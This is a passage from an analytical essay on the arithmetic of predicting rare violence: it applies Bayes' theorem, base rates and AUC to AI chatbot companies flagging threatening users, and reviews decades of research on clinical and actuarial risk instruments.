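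At a steady rate of 116.79 per 1,000 a year, about 44% of the violent group would face a new charge within five years, but the researchers found that only 30.8% did. Part of the difference is due to people who died or went to prison first. The rest suggests that new charges cluster soon after the first one. Dividing a yearly rate by 52 therefore gives a fair weekly rate for a random member of the public, but it may understate the danger in the first weeks after someone comes to the attention of the police.

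### The base rate among flagged users

When an investigator at OpenAI is deciding whether to call the police about a flagged user, the relevant base rate is the share of similar escalated accounts whose owners went on to attack someone, rather than the rate of violence among all users. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic has published that share.

Without a known rate of violence for flagged users, people may apply the general public's rate, in which only one person in 15,000 kills anybody in a year, and dismiss a man who has named his former girlfriend and listed his guns. Or they may apply the rate for the Washington group with violent charges to everyone who types a threat. The people in that group had allegedly done something to somebody that the authorities thought serious enough for a charge, while most flagged users have only written something. The studies of convicted threateners and of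 threats at school suggest that the rate for flagged users could be anywhere between these two rates.

The police can often find a better reference class than the company can, because OpenAI sees the chat but not the criminal record. If a man who threatens his former girlfriend has a domestic violence charge from last year, an officer can look it up in minutes, and the threat then deserves a much more urgent response. Companies therefore have reason to refer some cases that look doubtful from the chat alone, and officers have reason to check the record before they decide how to approach someone.

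Everyone belongs to many reference classes, each with its own base rate of violence, and there is no rule for choosing among them. In June 2025 Van Rootselaar was a teenager, a resident of a small Canadian town, someone the police knew from mental health calls, and someone OpenAI had banned over descriptions of gun violence.

Groups that match the person on every known fact contain few people, so their rates are unreliable. Even among the 2,232 people in the Washington study with a firearm misdemeanour charge, only 15 were later convicted of a violent crime under the FBI's definition, and chance alone could plausibly have made that number 8 or 25. A group that matched Van Rootselaar on all four facts might contain nobody else.

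### What the companies have counted

The nearest published figures from chat logs concern users' mental health. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimated that 0.15% of users active in a given week have conversations with explicit signs of potential suicidal planning or intent, and that 0.07% show possible signs of psychosis or mania. With 800 million weekly users, that was about 1.2 million and 560,000 people, with some people in both groups.

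OpenAI also reported that 0.01% of messages showed possible signs of psychosis or mania, a seventh of the share for users. Both figures cover the same week, and they differ only because one counts messages and the other counts users. These users sent about three such messages each, on average, along with many others about ordinary things.

OpenAI warns that small differences in measurement can significantly change estimates as low as these, and that detecting a useful share of the real cases means accepting some false positives. If no users showed signs of psychosis but the software wrongly flagged one in a thousand, the company would measure a prevalence of 0.1%, more than the 0.07% it reported. The published figures are useful as orders of magnitude, but a change from 0.07% to 0.09% might result only from a new version of the software.

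No AI company appears to have published a comparable figure for threats to other people. OpenAI could probably produce one, because it already treats such conversations as a separate category. It has reported a 52% improvement in how safely ChatGPT responds in "harm-to-others cases", but not how common those cases are.

The suicide figure is a poor substitute for a figure on threats to others. Someone in despair may confide in a chatbot because he wants help, while someone planning to kill has a reason to keep quiet, especially now that news outlets have covered companies reporting users to the police. That secrecy could make threats to others rarer than signs of suicidal planning, but much violent talk is harmless, and that talk could make threats more common.

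### The gap between talk and violence

A rough calculation can still show how much more common concerning talk may be than violence. Suppose 0.05% of users, a third of OpenAI's figure for suicidal planning, write something in a given week that a careful reader would take as a threat to someone else. With 1.2 billion weekly users, that would be 600,000 people.

At American rates, the same 1.2 billion users would face about 30,000 violent charges in that week, commit nearly 1,600 homicides and carry out three or four public mass attacks. The users who wrote something threatening would outnumber those facing a violent charge by 20 to one, the killers by about 380 to one, and the mass attackers by more than 170,000 to one.

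Multiplying the weekly homicide figure by 52 gives a yearly one, because hardly anyone commits a homicide every week, but this may not work for the number of people who write threatening messages. If the same 600,000 people write them week after week, the yearly total is also 600,000. If different people do so each week, it is 31 million. Suppose that one killer in twenty, or about 4,100 people, writes such a message at some point during the year. About one in 150 of the people who write threatening messages would then kill someone that year in the first case, and about one in 7,600 in the second.

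OpenAI could find out which is closer to the truth by counting how many different users its software flags over a year.

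## Why rare events produce mostly false alarms

The chance that a flagged user is a real attacker depends on the base rate and on how much more often the software flags attackers than harmless people. Bayes' theorem, the rule for updating a probability given new evidence, combines the two and is simplest to use with odds. If 100 users in 1,000 will commit violence, the probability for a random user is 10%, and the odds are 100 to 900, or 1 to 9.

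### Bayes' theorem in odds form

Suppose a company scans N users, and a share p of them will commit violence. Its software flags a share s of the violent users (the sensitivity) and a share f of the harmless ones (the false positive rate). That makes N × p × s true flags and N × (1 − p) × f false ones. Dividing the true flags by the false ones gives the odds that a flag is right, and N cancels out:

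odds after a flag = p / (1 − p) × s / f

Here p / (1 − p) is the odds before the flag, and s / f is the **likelihood ratio**, or how many times more often a flag occurs among true cases than among non-cases. The odds after a flag therefore equal the odds before it times the likelihood ratio. The PPV, which is a probability, equals the odds after the flag divided by one plus those odds.

In the earlier example of 1,000 users, the software flagged 80% of the violent users and 10% of the harmless ones, so its likelihood ratio was 8. Multiplying the prior odds of 1 to 9 by 8 gives odds of 8 to 9, which is a probability of 8/17, or 47%, the same PPV as before.

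A positive result from the same test is more likely to be correct where the condition is common than where it is rare. In the lecture slides *Base Rates and Bayes' Theorem*, Vrieze (2016) imagines two clinics that use a test with 87.5% sensitivity and 90% specificity. In the clinic where 1% of patients have the disease, a patient who tests positive has an 8% chance of having it. In the clinic where 25% have it, the chance is 74%.

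### From suicide to civil commitment

Psychologists ran into this problem in the 1950s. In *Detection of Suicidal Patients* (1954), Rosen described the limits on predicting suicide and argued that they apply to other infrequent events. Meehl and Rosen made the argument about psychological tests in general in *Antecedent probability and the efficiency of psychometric signs, patterns, or cutting scores* (1955).

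Meehl and Rosen argued that a test is efficient only if using it leads to more correct decisions than relying on base rates alone. They complained that studies of tests almost never reported base rates, so readers could not tell which tests met this standard.

The rarer the outcome, the harder it is for a test to be right more often than a blanket guess that nobody is a case. Vrieze gives figures for one scale of the MMPI, a long personality questionnaire. When 45% of the people tested were true cases, the scale classified 82% of people correctly, while calling everyone a non-case would have been right 55% of the time. When only 16% were true cases, the scale was right 74% of the time, while calling everyone a non-case would have been right 84% of the time.

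A prediction that no chatbot user will ever commit serious violence is right about nearly every user, which makes it almost impossible to beat on accuracy, but it misses every attacker. Meehl and Rosen's standard, which compares software with this kind of prediction, treats a missed attacker and a false alarm as equally bad. Hardly anyone believes they are, so software can fail the standard and still be useful. But the comparison shows why a company's claim to classify 99.9% of users correctly would be very weak evidence that its software can identify attackers.

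In *On the Justifications for Civil Commitment*, a paper about the power to confine mentally ill people who have committed no crime, Livermore, Malmquist and Meehl (1968) applied the arithmetic to predicting who will kill. They assumed that one person in 1,000 will kill, and that an exceptionally good test is 95% accurate for killers and non-killers alike. If 100,000 people take the test, it correctly identifies 95 of the 100 who will kill, but it also wrongly identifies 4,995 of the other 99,900 as killers.

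Locking up all 5,090 would confine about 53 harmless people for every killer (the article gives 54). The article argues that this is plainly unjustifiable in a legal system where letting ten guilty men go free is considered better than punishing one innocent man.

The paper's base rate is high if it refers to a single year, but the paper doesn't specify a period. At the American rate of about one killer per 15,000 people a year, the same test would flag nearly 800 harmless people for each killer it identified.

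They also considered testing only people with paranoia. If these people were five times as likely to kill as everybody else, one in 200 would be a killer, and confining them all would mean confining 199 harmless people for each killer. Confining only those who tested positive would reduce that to about ten, but about ten of every eleven people confined would still be harmless.

Those numbers were invented, but a large study of suicide produced the same pattern. Pokorny (1983), in *Prediction of suicide in psychiatric patients*, examined 4,800 men admitted to a US veterans' hospital, using most of the measures that earlier researchers had linked to suicide. He rated 803 of them as high risk. Over the next five years, 30 of the 803 died by suicide (3.7%), compared with 37 of the other 3,997 (0.9%). The high-risk men were four times as likely to die by suicide, but 96% of the high-risk ratings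 were false alarms, and the ratings missed more than half of the suicides.

People find this hard to keep in mind even when they know the numbers. According to *Equating Inverse Probabilities in Implicit Personality Judgments*, Meehl and Rosen noticed that their colleagues tended to confuse a sign's sensitivity with its predictive accuracy. Readers could misread the figures on leakage before school attacks in the same way. *Musculoskeletal surgeons use mixed reasoning rather than pure Bayesian strategies* (2026) found that many surgeons still neglect base rates to some degree when they interpret test results. A police officer who hears that a company's software is "99.9% accurate" could easily take that figure as the chance that the person he is about to visit intends violence.

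### A billion users

Suppose a chatbot has a billion users, and 1,000 of them, or one in a million, will carry out an attack in the next year. That is a bit below the rate of public mass attacks, broadly defined. Suppose also that the company's software has a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 99.9%, which would be far better than the test Livermore and colleagues called exceptionally accurate.

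| | Will attack | Will not | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 900 | 999,999 | 1,000,899 |
| Not flagged | 100 | 998,999,001 | 998,999,101 |
| Total | 1,000 | 999,999,000 | 1,000,000,000 |

Of the 1,000,899 flagged users, 900 are attackers, so the positive predictive value (PPV) is about 0.09%, or roughly one in 1,100. In odds form, the odds that a user is an attacker start at 1 to 999,999, and a flag multiplies them by the likelihood ratio, 0.9 / 0.001 = 900, which brings them to about 1 to 1,111.

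The PPV depends on what the company is looking for. Suppose it wanted to find every user who will kill somebody within a year. If users killed at the American rate, there would be about 67,000 people to find, and software with the same sensitivity and specificity would have a PPV of nearly 6%. It would be hard to keep the sensitivity at 90%, though, because many homicides are unplanned.

The example also assumes that the 99.9% applies to users over a whole year. Software that checks each message separately has many more chances to make a mistake. If it wrongly flagged one harmless message in 1,000 and its mistakes were independent, someone who writes 1,200 messages a year would have a 70% chance of at least one false flag. In practice the mistakes would cluster, so a horror writer would get dozens of false flags and most people would get none.

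How good would the software have to be for most of its flags to be right? Rearranging Bayes' theorem gives the highest false positive rate that is compatible with a chosen PPV:

f = s × p / (1 − p) × (1 − PPV) / PPV

With one attacker per million users and a sensitivity of 90%, the results are as follows.

| Chosen PPV | Highest false positive rate | False flags among a billion users |
|---|---|---|
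| 1% | 89 in a million | 89,100 |
| 10% | 8 in a million | 8,100 |
| 50% | 9 in 10 million | 900 |
| 90% | 1 in 10 million | 100 |

For half of its flags to be right, the software could wrongly flag only about nine in every ten million harmless users, a specificity of 99.99991%.

Catching more of the attackers barely raises the PPV. If the software caught all 1,000 instead of 900, the PPV would rise from 0.09% to 0.10%, whereas halving the false positive rate would double it. Computer security engineers have the same problem with programs that watch a network for intruders. Axelsson, in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (2000), showed that under reasonable assumptions the false alarm rate is the limiting factor for such a program, and that the rate it needs may be too low to achieve.

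In a footnote to its mental health estimates, OpenAI describes the problem as a trade-off between precision (PPV) and recall (sensitivity). It compares the task to testing for a disease that affects one person in 10,000, where even a highly accurate test may flag more healthy people than sick ones. At that prevalence, a test with 99% sensitivity and specificity would flag about 100 healthy people for each sick one.

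Conversations that indicate suicidal planning are much more common than attacks. OpenAI estimates that 0.15% of weekly users have them. Software with a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 99.9% would be correct for about 57% of the users it flagged for suicidal planning, compared with 0.09% of those it flagged as attackers. A company's experience with detecting suicidal conversations may therefore make it too optimistic about predicting attacks.

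### Adding a second review

Suppose that employees read all the flagged conversations in the billion-user example, and that their decision to pass a case on has a likelihood ratio of 50. They might pass on 90% of the attackers and 1.8% of the harmless users. The odds after both stages are the starting odds times both likelihood ratios:

1 / 999,999 × 900 × 50 = 0.045

The employees would pass on 810 attackers and 18,000 harmless people, a PPV of about 4%. They would have to read about 2,700 cases a day, and they would miss 90 of the attackers the software had found.

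If investigators formed a third stage with the same likelihood ratio of 50, they would refer 729 attackers and 324 harmless people, for a PPV of 69%. So a process that starts with a million flags, most of them false, can in principle end with mostly correct referrals.

Multiplying the likelihood ratios is valid only if the software and the reviewer err independently. This means the reviewer must be no more likely to wrongly flag the harmless users whom the software wrongly flags than other harmless users, and no more likely to recognise the attackers whom the software catches than those it misses. In Vrieze's slides, a second, independent test raises the chance of disease in the high-risk clinic from 74% to 98%. Vrieze also warns that such independent evidence is rare and that combining correlated tests is tricky.

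Software and reviewers who read the same chat make correlated errors. The software removes nearly all the harmless users a reviewer could easily recognize, such as those who want a recipe or help with a spreadsheet. Most of the harmless people who remain have written something that looks like a threat, and it will often look like a threat to the reviewer too. If reviewers wrongly flag 18% of these people instead of 1.8%, the likelihood ratio for their review falls from 50 to 5, and the PPV after both stages is about 0.4%.

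Reviewers can partly avoid this problem by using information that the software ignored, such as the rest of a novelist's chat history, and human review is then particularly good at correcting the software's mistakes. Evidence from outside the chat is better still. The officers who searched the South Korean man's home for hazardous materials could have reached a wrong conclusion, but the ambiguity of his message to Claude would not have been the cause.

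The rarity of attackers does not by itself prove that most referrals are mistaken. If one user in a million is a future attacker, OpenAI's 1.2 billion weekly users would include 1,200 of them, enough for all of its 800 or so referrals a year to be correct. But among a million automated flags, at least 998,800 would have to be false, however good the software is. If the aim is to predict attacks this rare, it is therefore safe to assume that most people flagged by software are harmless. Whether the same is true of people who are referred depends on how much human review improves the selection.

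### What an AUC means at a strict threshold

The billion-user example assumed a sensitivity of 90% at a specificity of 99.9%. Researchers more often report an AUC, which summarises performance over all thresholds, including some far too loose for a company with a billion users to use.

Converting an AUC into a sensitivity requires a model of the scores. The usual model has two bell curves of equal width, one for harmless users and one for attackers, with the attackers' curve further to the right. The AUC determines the distance between their centres:

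distance in standard deviations = √2 × z(AUC)

Here z(AUC) is the point on a standard bell curve where the area to the left equals the AUC. For an AUC of 0.75, z is 0.67 and the average attacker scores 0.95 standard deviations above the average harmless user. A specificity of 99.9% puts the threshold 3.09 standard deviations above the average harmless user, which is 2.14 above the average attacker. Only about 2% of attackers score that high.

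The table applies this to the billion users and 1,000 attackers. At this specificity, the software produces about a million false flags regardless of its AUC.

| AUC | Attackers flagged, out of 1,000 | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 16 | 1 in 61,000 |
| 0.85 | 52 | 1 in 19,000 |
| 0.95 | 222 | 1 in 4,500 |
| 0.99 | 579 | 1 in 1,700 |
| 0.999 | 900 | 1 in 1,100 |

*Violence risk assessment as a medical intervention* (Roychowdhury and Adshead, 2014) cites a meta-analysis in which most tools for assessing the risk of violence had AUCs between 0.7 and 0.8. A tool like that would catch about 16 of the 1,000 attackers in the example. The 90% sensitivity I assumed for the software corresponds to an AUC of 0.999.

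A weaker tool would produce mostly false alarms even at a stricter threshold. The false positive rate of nine in ten million gave a PPV of 50% only because the sensitivity stayed at 90%. Under the two-curve model, software with an AUC of 0.95 would catch about seven of the 1,000 attackers at that false positive rate. It would still raise 900 false alarms, so its PPV would be under 1%.

The model may be wrong at such extremes, where researchers have very few cases to check it against. Suppose a fifth of attackers write detailed plans of a kind that almost no harmless user writes, while the rest are indistinguishable from other users. Software that recognised those plans would have an AUC of only 0.60, but it would catch 200 of the 1,000 attackers with hardly any false flags. A company that wants to show how well its software works should therefore report the sensitivity at the threshold it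 uses.

### Objections to the arithmetic

One objection is that flagged users are not a random sample of the public, so the estimate should not start from a base rate of one in a million. A man who has told a chatbot whom he wants to shoot is obviously more dangerous than the average user.

The calculation already accounts for his threat. The software flagged him because of what he wrote, and the likelihood ratio of 900 measures how much that flag should raise the estimate. Starting from a higher base rate because he made a threat, and then multiplying by the likelihood ratio, would count the threat twice.

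The objection holds for information that the software did not use. In the Washington State study, the yearly chance of a serious violent charge was one in 3,100 for adults with only an infraction and one in 63 for those with a violent misdemeanour charge. Evidence with a likelihood ratio of 50 would raise those chances to 1.6% and 45%, if it were equally informative in both groups. Psychiatrists have responded similarly to pessimism about their own predictions. Roychowdhury and Adshead note that later studies found higher rates of violence among people with mental disorders than critics first supposed.

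Another valid objection is that a low PPV can still be a large rise over the base rate. People who quote the PPV alone often miss this. In the billion-user example, a flagged user is 900 times as likely as the average user to carry out an attack. Even Roychowdhury and Adshead miss it when they describe a test with a PPV of 50%, in a group where 10% of patients are violent, as no more accurate than tossing a coin. Flagging patients at random would give a PPV of 10%, so the test's PPV is five times what chance would give.

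*The 'double whammy' of low prevalence in clinical risk prediction* (Fanshawe and Fazel, 2021) argues that raising a patient's estimated suicide risk from 1% to between 5% and 10% can be informative alongside a clinical assessment. The higher estimate could prompt a doctor to make a safety plan with the patient, which imposes little burden. Whether a much smaller probability of violence could justify a call to the police depends on how much harm a false alarm and a missed case would each do.

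In *Multiple-Versus Single-Index Predictors of Dangerousness, Suicide, and Other Rare Behaviors*, Vanderplas and Vanderplas object that the whole problem comes from relying on a single sign. They give an example in which only 100 people in 100,000 are true cases, and a rule combining three variables identifies 70% of them with no false alarms.

Combining signs can help. If a gun purchase, a named target and a chosen date each appeared in the chats of 90% of attackers and 1% of harmless users, and the signs were independent, all three would appear in the chats of 73% of attackers and one in a million harmless users. The PPV in the billion-user example would then be 42%. But the signs are not independent, since a thriller writer's chats may well contain all three.

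The problem also disappears if we assume a rule with no false alarms, because its PPV is 100% at any base rate. Showing that a real rule is that good would take an enormous test. Even if a rule flagged none of 100,000 harmless people, its actual false positive rate could still plausibly be as high as three in 100,000, which would mean 30,000 false flags among a billion users.

### Too few attackers to measure

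Rarity also makes accuracy hard to estimate, which is half of the "double whammy" that Fanshawe and Fazel describe. To have a 90% chance of detecting a factor that doubles a 1% risk, researchers need more than 5,000 people if half of the population has the factor, and more than 14,000 if a tenth does. At a base rate of one in a million, they would need roughly 10,000 times as many.

Even a well-measured predictor is usually too weak to overcome a low base rate. Fanshawe and Fazel calculate that at a starting risk of 1%, reaching a PPV of 10%, 25% or 50% requires a likelihood ratio of 11, 33 or 99 respectively, and they note that ratios this large may be unachievable. At a starting risk of one in a million, a PPV of 10% requires a likelihood ratio of about 111,000.

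More complex software does not make up for a shortage of cases. A common rule of thumb calls for at least ten events per risk factor, but Fanshawe and Fazel describe a machine-learning study that examined 2,978 risk factors using 222 suicide events. With so few events per factor, a program can easily find chance patterns that don't hold for new people.

Chatbot companies have many users but know of very few attackers, so they can't measure a detector's accuracy precisely. If a company tested its software on the chats of 30 known attackers and the software flagged 27, the measured sensitivity would be 90%, but the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from 73% to 98%. Following up flagged users would also give uncertain results. With the PPV of 0.09% from the billion-user example, a company that tracked 1,000 flagged users for a year would have about a 41% chance of finding no attackers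 and a 23% chance of finding two or more.

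## How well clinicians and risk instruments have predicted violence

Predictions of violence are easier to test among prisoners and psychiatric patients than among chatbot users. Violence is common enough among prisoners and patients that researchers can follow a few hundred of them for several years and count how many predictions came true. The clinicians and risk instruments in these studies also used interviews, medical files and criminal records, which a company reading a chat log doesn't have.

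### Predictions by clinicians

A prediction that someone is dangerous is usually hard to check, because the authorities then lock that person up. A 1966 US Supreme Court ruling made such a check possible. New York State had kept a prisoner, Johnnie Baxstrom, in a secure hospital after his sentence ran out in 1961, and the court ruled that the procedure denied him the equal protection of the law. The state then had to move about 970 patients from its two maximum-security hospitals to ordinary psychiatric ones. Two psychiatrists had certified each of them as mentally ill and dangerous.

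*Operation Baxstrom After One Year* reports no significant problems. The ordinary hospitals had already released more than 200 of the patients and had found only seven too dangerous to keep. *The Community Adjustment and Criminal Activity of the Baxstrom Patients* (1972) reports that after four years, 27% were living in the community, about half were still in ordinary hospitals, 14% had died, and only 3% were in a prison or a hospital for the criminally insane. In *From Dangerousness to Risk Assessment of Community Violence* (2000), Steadman, who helped carry out this research, puts the error at about four patients who were not assaultive for every one who was.

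Steadman and his colleague Joseph Cocozza also examined 98 patients who had returned to the community, 14 of whom later attacked or robbed somebody. The two researchers found that a simple rule, selecting patients who were under 50 and had a relatively serious criminal record, would have identified most of the 14. Of the 36 patients who fitted this description, 11 became violent, compared with 3 of the other 62.

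The rule flagged 11 of the 14 patients who were violent, a sensitivity of 79%, but 25 of its 36 flags were wrong. It made 28 errors in total, while predicting that nobody would be violent would have produced 14, so it failed Meehl and Rosen's test of beating the base rate. It would probably have done even worse on new patients, because the researchers had chosen the rule to fit these 98.

The Baxstrom patients were an imperfect test of psychiatrists' skill. They were mostly middle-aged and had spent an average of 14 years in institutions, so their certificates of dangerousness may have dated from when they were much younger. But the state was still holding them on the basis of those certificates.

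Monahan's *Clinical Prediction of Violent Behavior* (1981) reviewed the first wave of studies and concluded that psychiatrists and psychologists were right in "no more than one out of three predictions" of violence over several years. This conclusion applied to institutionalised people who had a psychiatric diagnosis and had been violent before. Two years later, Justice Harry Blackmun relied on it in a Supreme Court dissent, writing that psychiatric testimony about future dangerousness was wrong two times out of three.

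Predictions of violence that are right one time in three can still be far better than chance. Mossman (2000), in *Assessing the Risk of Violence*, shows this with one of the studies that Monahan reviewed. Clinicians judged 49 of 435 offenders to be dangerous, and 35% of those 49 were violent within five years, compared with 8% of the 386 judged safe. Across the whole group, 11% became violent, so a judgement of "dangerous" roughly tripled the estimated risk.

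Mossman also recalculated the results of four of the early studies as AUCs. One was 0.48, slightly worse than guessing, and another was 0.82. The average was 0.67, which is better than chance but still allows many errors.

*The accuracy of predictions of violence to others* (Lidz, Mulvey and Gardner, 1993) describes a more careful test in the emergency department of a psychiatric hospital. Clinicians identified 357 patients as likely to be violent towards someone. The researchers matched each of these patients with another of the same sex, race, age and admission status, and followed both groups for six months. They interviewed the patients and someone who knew each patient well, and checked official records.

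Of the patients who worried the clinicians, 53% used physical force against someone or threatened someone with a weapon, compared with 36% of the comparison group. More than half of the predictions of violence were correct, a higher share than Monahan's one in three, mainly because the base rate was so high. Clinicians had predicted violence only about 1.4 times as often for patients who became violent as for those who did not.

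Matching patients by age and sex hid some of the clinicians' skill, since they got no credit for knowing that young men are more often violent than old women. Their predictions for female patients were no better than chance. Steadman attributes this to clinicians underestimating how often these women were violent.

### From risk factors to a risk category

An actuarial instrument replaces the clinician's judgement with a score computed from fixed risk factors by a set rule. One of the most widely used is the Violence Risk Appraisal Guide, or VRAG. According to *Replicating the Violence Risk Appraisal Guide*, the VRAG's developers started with 618 mentally disordered violent offenders at a hospital in Penetanguishene, Ontario. They followed the men for an average of 6.8 years after discharge, recorded new violent charges and convictions, and looked for characteristics that distinguished those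 who reoffended.

The developers published a revised version, the VRAG-R, in 2013. *Discrimination and Calibration Properties of the Violence Risk Appraisal Guide–Revised* lists its 12 items and the range of points for each.

| Item | Lowest | Highest |
|---|---|---|
| Lived with both parents until 16 | −2 | +2 |
| Trouble at elementary school | −3 | +4 |
| Alcohol or drug problems | −2 | +4 |
| Marital status at the time of the offence | −1 | +1 |
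| Non-violent criminal record | −3 | +5 |
| Failure on an earlier conditional release | −2 | +4 |
| Age at the time of the offence | −7 | +2 |
| Violent criminal record | −2 | +4 |
| Earlier admissions to prison | −2 | +6 |
| Conduct disorder before 15 | −2 | +5 |
| History of sexual offending | −2 | +3 |
| Antisocial behaviour, from a psychopathy checklist | −6 | +6 |

The assessor adds up the points, and the total, which can range from −34 to +46, places the person in one of nine bins. Each bin has a probability of violent reoffending, taken from people the developers followed. If 35% of the offenders in a bin reoffended within a given period, the instrument assigns a 35% probability to the next person placed in it. Researchers disagree about how far a group rate applies to an individual.

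None of the 12 items is about what the person wants, says or plans, so a man's score would stay the same if he announced that he would kill his neighbour tomorrow. A chatbot company would struggle to fill in most of the table. Scoring the VRAG-R takes one to four hours and requires an interview, according to the Public Safety Risk Assessment Clearinghouse's *Violence Risk Appraisal Guide Revised (VRAG-R)*.

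The other main approach is structured professional judgement, in which a fixed list of factors guides a clinician's rating but does not determine it. The leading tool is the HCR-20 (Historical Clinical Risk Management-20). It has ten items about the patient's history, such as earlier violence, five about present mental state, and five about future circumstances, such as whether the patient will have support. In the second version, according to *Prediction of Violence, Suicide Behaviors and Suicide Ideation*, the clinician scores each item 0 if absent, 1 if possibly present and 2 if present. The clinician then judges the overall risk to be low, moderate or high and names measures to reduce it.

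Two patients with the same total can therefore receive different ratings. Both might score 20 out of 40, but if one has just stopped taking his medication and is about to move back in with the brother he once stabbed, the clinician can rate him as high risk and recommend that he live elsewhere. The tool's developers warned, in a passage that Steadman quotes, that cut-off scores for clinical use might be "neither possible nor desirable".

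Mossman reports that research has consistently found simple formulas to be better than clinicians' judgement at predicting violence and many other outcomes. A formula also gives the same answer each time, and others can inspect how it reached that answer. Many clinicians would still expect their own judgement to be better, because they notice things that no formula includes.

### The MacArthur classification tree

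In the MacArthur Violence Risk Assessment Study, Steadman and his colleagues improved on earlier work in two ways. They interviewed 939 patients every ten weeks during their first year after leaving acute psychiatric care, and they combined the patients' own reports with agency records and reports from people who knew them. They therefore learned of much violence that never led to an arrest. In the first 20 weeks, 18.6% of the patients were violent.

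They also stopped trying to classify every patient. They used a classification tree, a series of questions in which each answer determines the next, to find groups whose rate of violence was at least twice the average or at most half of it, and left the other patients unclassified. In the three high-risk groups, an average of 45% of patients became violent within 20 weeks, compared with 5% in the four low-risk groups. Together these seven groups contained nearly three quarters of the patients.

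Even in the high-risk groups, more than half of the patients were not violent during those weeks, despite the ninefold difference in risk. Mossman adds that the tree's AUC of 0.82 was almost certainly too high, because the researchers designed the tree around these 939 people and did not correct for that.

He also doubts that such a tool would change what clinicians do. He imagines an instrument with an AUC of 0.83, applied to 320 inpatients of whom a quarter will become seriously violent. It sorts them into 120 patients with a 50% risk and 200 with a 10% risk. He argues that most clinicians would take careful precautions with both groups, because they would not want to defend ignoring a 10% risk of serious violence in front of a jury. If the hospital instead singles out only patients with a risk of 75% or of 4%, 188 of the 320 are left unclassified, and their average risk is 26%, about the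 same as before testing.

This objection is strongest when the patient needs the precaution anyway, as with treatment and regular appointments. It is weaker for a police visit, where the difference between a 10% and a 50% risk could easily change the decision.

### The pooled evidence

Seena Fazel and colleagues published the best-known meta-analysis of risk instruments in 2012, covering 73 samples and 24,827 people. For violence, the median PPV was about 41%. The median negative predictive value (NPV), the share of unflagged people who are not violent, was above 90%. The instruments were therefore better at identifying people who would not be violent than people who would.

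The 41% comes from groups in which violence was common. An instrument that flags violent people three times as often as nonviolent people has a PPV of 41% in a group where 19% become violent. If the same instrument were used to find the one person in 15,000 who will kill somebody this year, only about one in 5,000 of its flags would be correct.

The high NPV also depends on the base rate, but it rises as the base rate falls. When only one person in 15,000 will kill, a tool that flags people at random has an NPV of 99.99%.

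*Violence risk assessment instruments in forensic psychiatric populations* (Ogonah, Seyedsalehi and colleagues, 2023) reviewed 50 studies of 36 instruments, covering 10,460 patients leaving secure psychiatric hospitals in 12 countries. For violent reoffending, the pooled AUC was 0.69 for both the VRAG and the second version of the HCR-20. The HCR-20's ten historical items alone had an AUC of 0.72. The difference is not reliable, but there is no sign that adding the items about the patient's present state and future circumstances improved the ranking.

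Only nine of the 50 studies reported sensitivity, specificity or predictive values. For violent reoffending, sensitivity ranged from 33% to 80%, specificity from 55% to 85%, and positive predictive value from 30% to 74%. Even at 85% specificity, a tool screening a billion harmless users would wrongly flag 150 million of them.

Ogonah and colleagues rated 49 of the 50 studies at high risk of bias, partly because nearly all of them did not check whether the predicted probabilities matched what happened. The pooled AUCs may therefore be somewhat off. But they are close to Mossman's average of 0.67 for clinicians in the early studies, so half a century of work on instruments has not raised the AUC dramatically. The patients and methods differed too much for a more exact comparison.

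### The same AUC with rare violence

*A Novel Approach to Determining Violence Risk in Schizophrenia* (Singh, Grann and colleagues, 2012) applied a simple tool to 13,806 people in Swedish national registers who had left hospital with a diagnosis of schizophrenia. Violent convictions were rare in this group. The tool gives one point each for being male, being young (the cut-off was 32), having a criminal conviction, abusing alcohol and abusing drugs.

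The researchers developed the tool on half of the group. Of the 6,645 people in that half whom they could follow for a year, 47 (0.7%) were convicted of a violent crime. The tool's AUC was 0.67, similar to that of the leading instruments in secure hospitals. This is how it performed at different thresholds.

| Points needed for a flag | People flagged | Later convicted of violence | PPV | Sensitivity |
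|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4,286 | 41 | 1.0% | 87% |
| 3 | 2,131 | 26 | 1.2% | 55% |
| 4 | 862 | 14 | 1.6% | 30% |
| 5 | 221 | 3 | 1.4% | 6% |

At the threshold the researchers chose, the tool correctly identified 41 violent patients and raised 4,245 false alarms. A stricter threshold hardly helped, because even among people with all five risk factors, only three in 221 had a violent conviction within the year.

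Singh and colleagues intended the tool to spare low-risk patients a long assessment, not to pick out dangerous ones, and it works reasonably well for that purpose. Of the 2,359 people below the threshold, only six had a violent conviction in the first year. The positive predictive value (PPV) rose to about 5% over five years, because more people had time to offend. At one year, the PPV would have been 13% if the base rate had been 10%.

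Convictions miss a lot of violence, so the true PPV was higher than 1%. But the researchers counted threats and intimidation as violent crimes, and the PPV for serious attacks alone would be lower.

### Police cases and hospital wards

Reviewers at OpenAI or Anthropic assess people who have just alarmed somebody, so their work is more like that of a police threat-assessment unit than that of clinicians who assess hospital patients at discharge.

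Pham, Nunes and colleagues (2025), in *The Factor Structure of Intimate Partner Violence Risk*, studied the files of men whom Canadian police had referred to such a unit, all accused of violence against a current or former partner. The researchers followed 227 of the men for about four years on average, and 112 of them (49%) had a new charge or conviction for violence.

The researchers combined the items from three risk tools and sorted them statistically into six groups. The group of items on criminal history, substance abuse and similar problems predicted new violence with an AUC of 0.69. The group on threats, including threats to kill, had an AUC of 0.54, not reliably better than guessing. So men who had made threats during the offence were not clearly more likely to be violent again than men who had not.

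Despite this result, a threat could still distinguish these men from the general population. The police may have referred many of them because of threats, and a sign that helped select a group is less useful for ranking its members. Among people who have already caused alarm, an officer would apparently learn more from their criminal records than from how threatening they had been.

In the same study, half of the men who offended violently again took more than 384 days to do so. A rule that requires imminent harm would suit many of these cases poorly, as it did Van Rootselaar's.

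Predictions over much shorter periods can be more accurate. *Instruments for Short-Term (24 h) Violence Risk Assessment* (Väätäinen, Björkqvist and colleagues, 2025) reviewed nine studies of adolescents in institutions such as psychiatric wards. Staff, mostly nurses, scored the adolescents' risk of violence over the next 24 hours. Three of the instruments had AUCs between 0.70 and 0.95. A fourth, the DASA, had AUCs between 0.50 and 0.69, but it was not designed for this age group.

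With the Brøset Violence Checklist, one of the better instruments, a nurse records whether the patient is confused, irritable or boisterous, and whether he has threatened anyone or attacked objects. The nurse has seen these signs herself, and recently. Violence is also frequent on psychiatric wards. Väätäinen and colleagues cite a Greek study of acute adolescent units that recorded about ten violent incidents a week. Their definition of violence includes verbal threats, so these tools partly predict that a patient who is already making threats will make more the next day.

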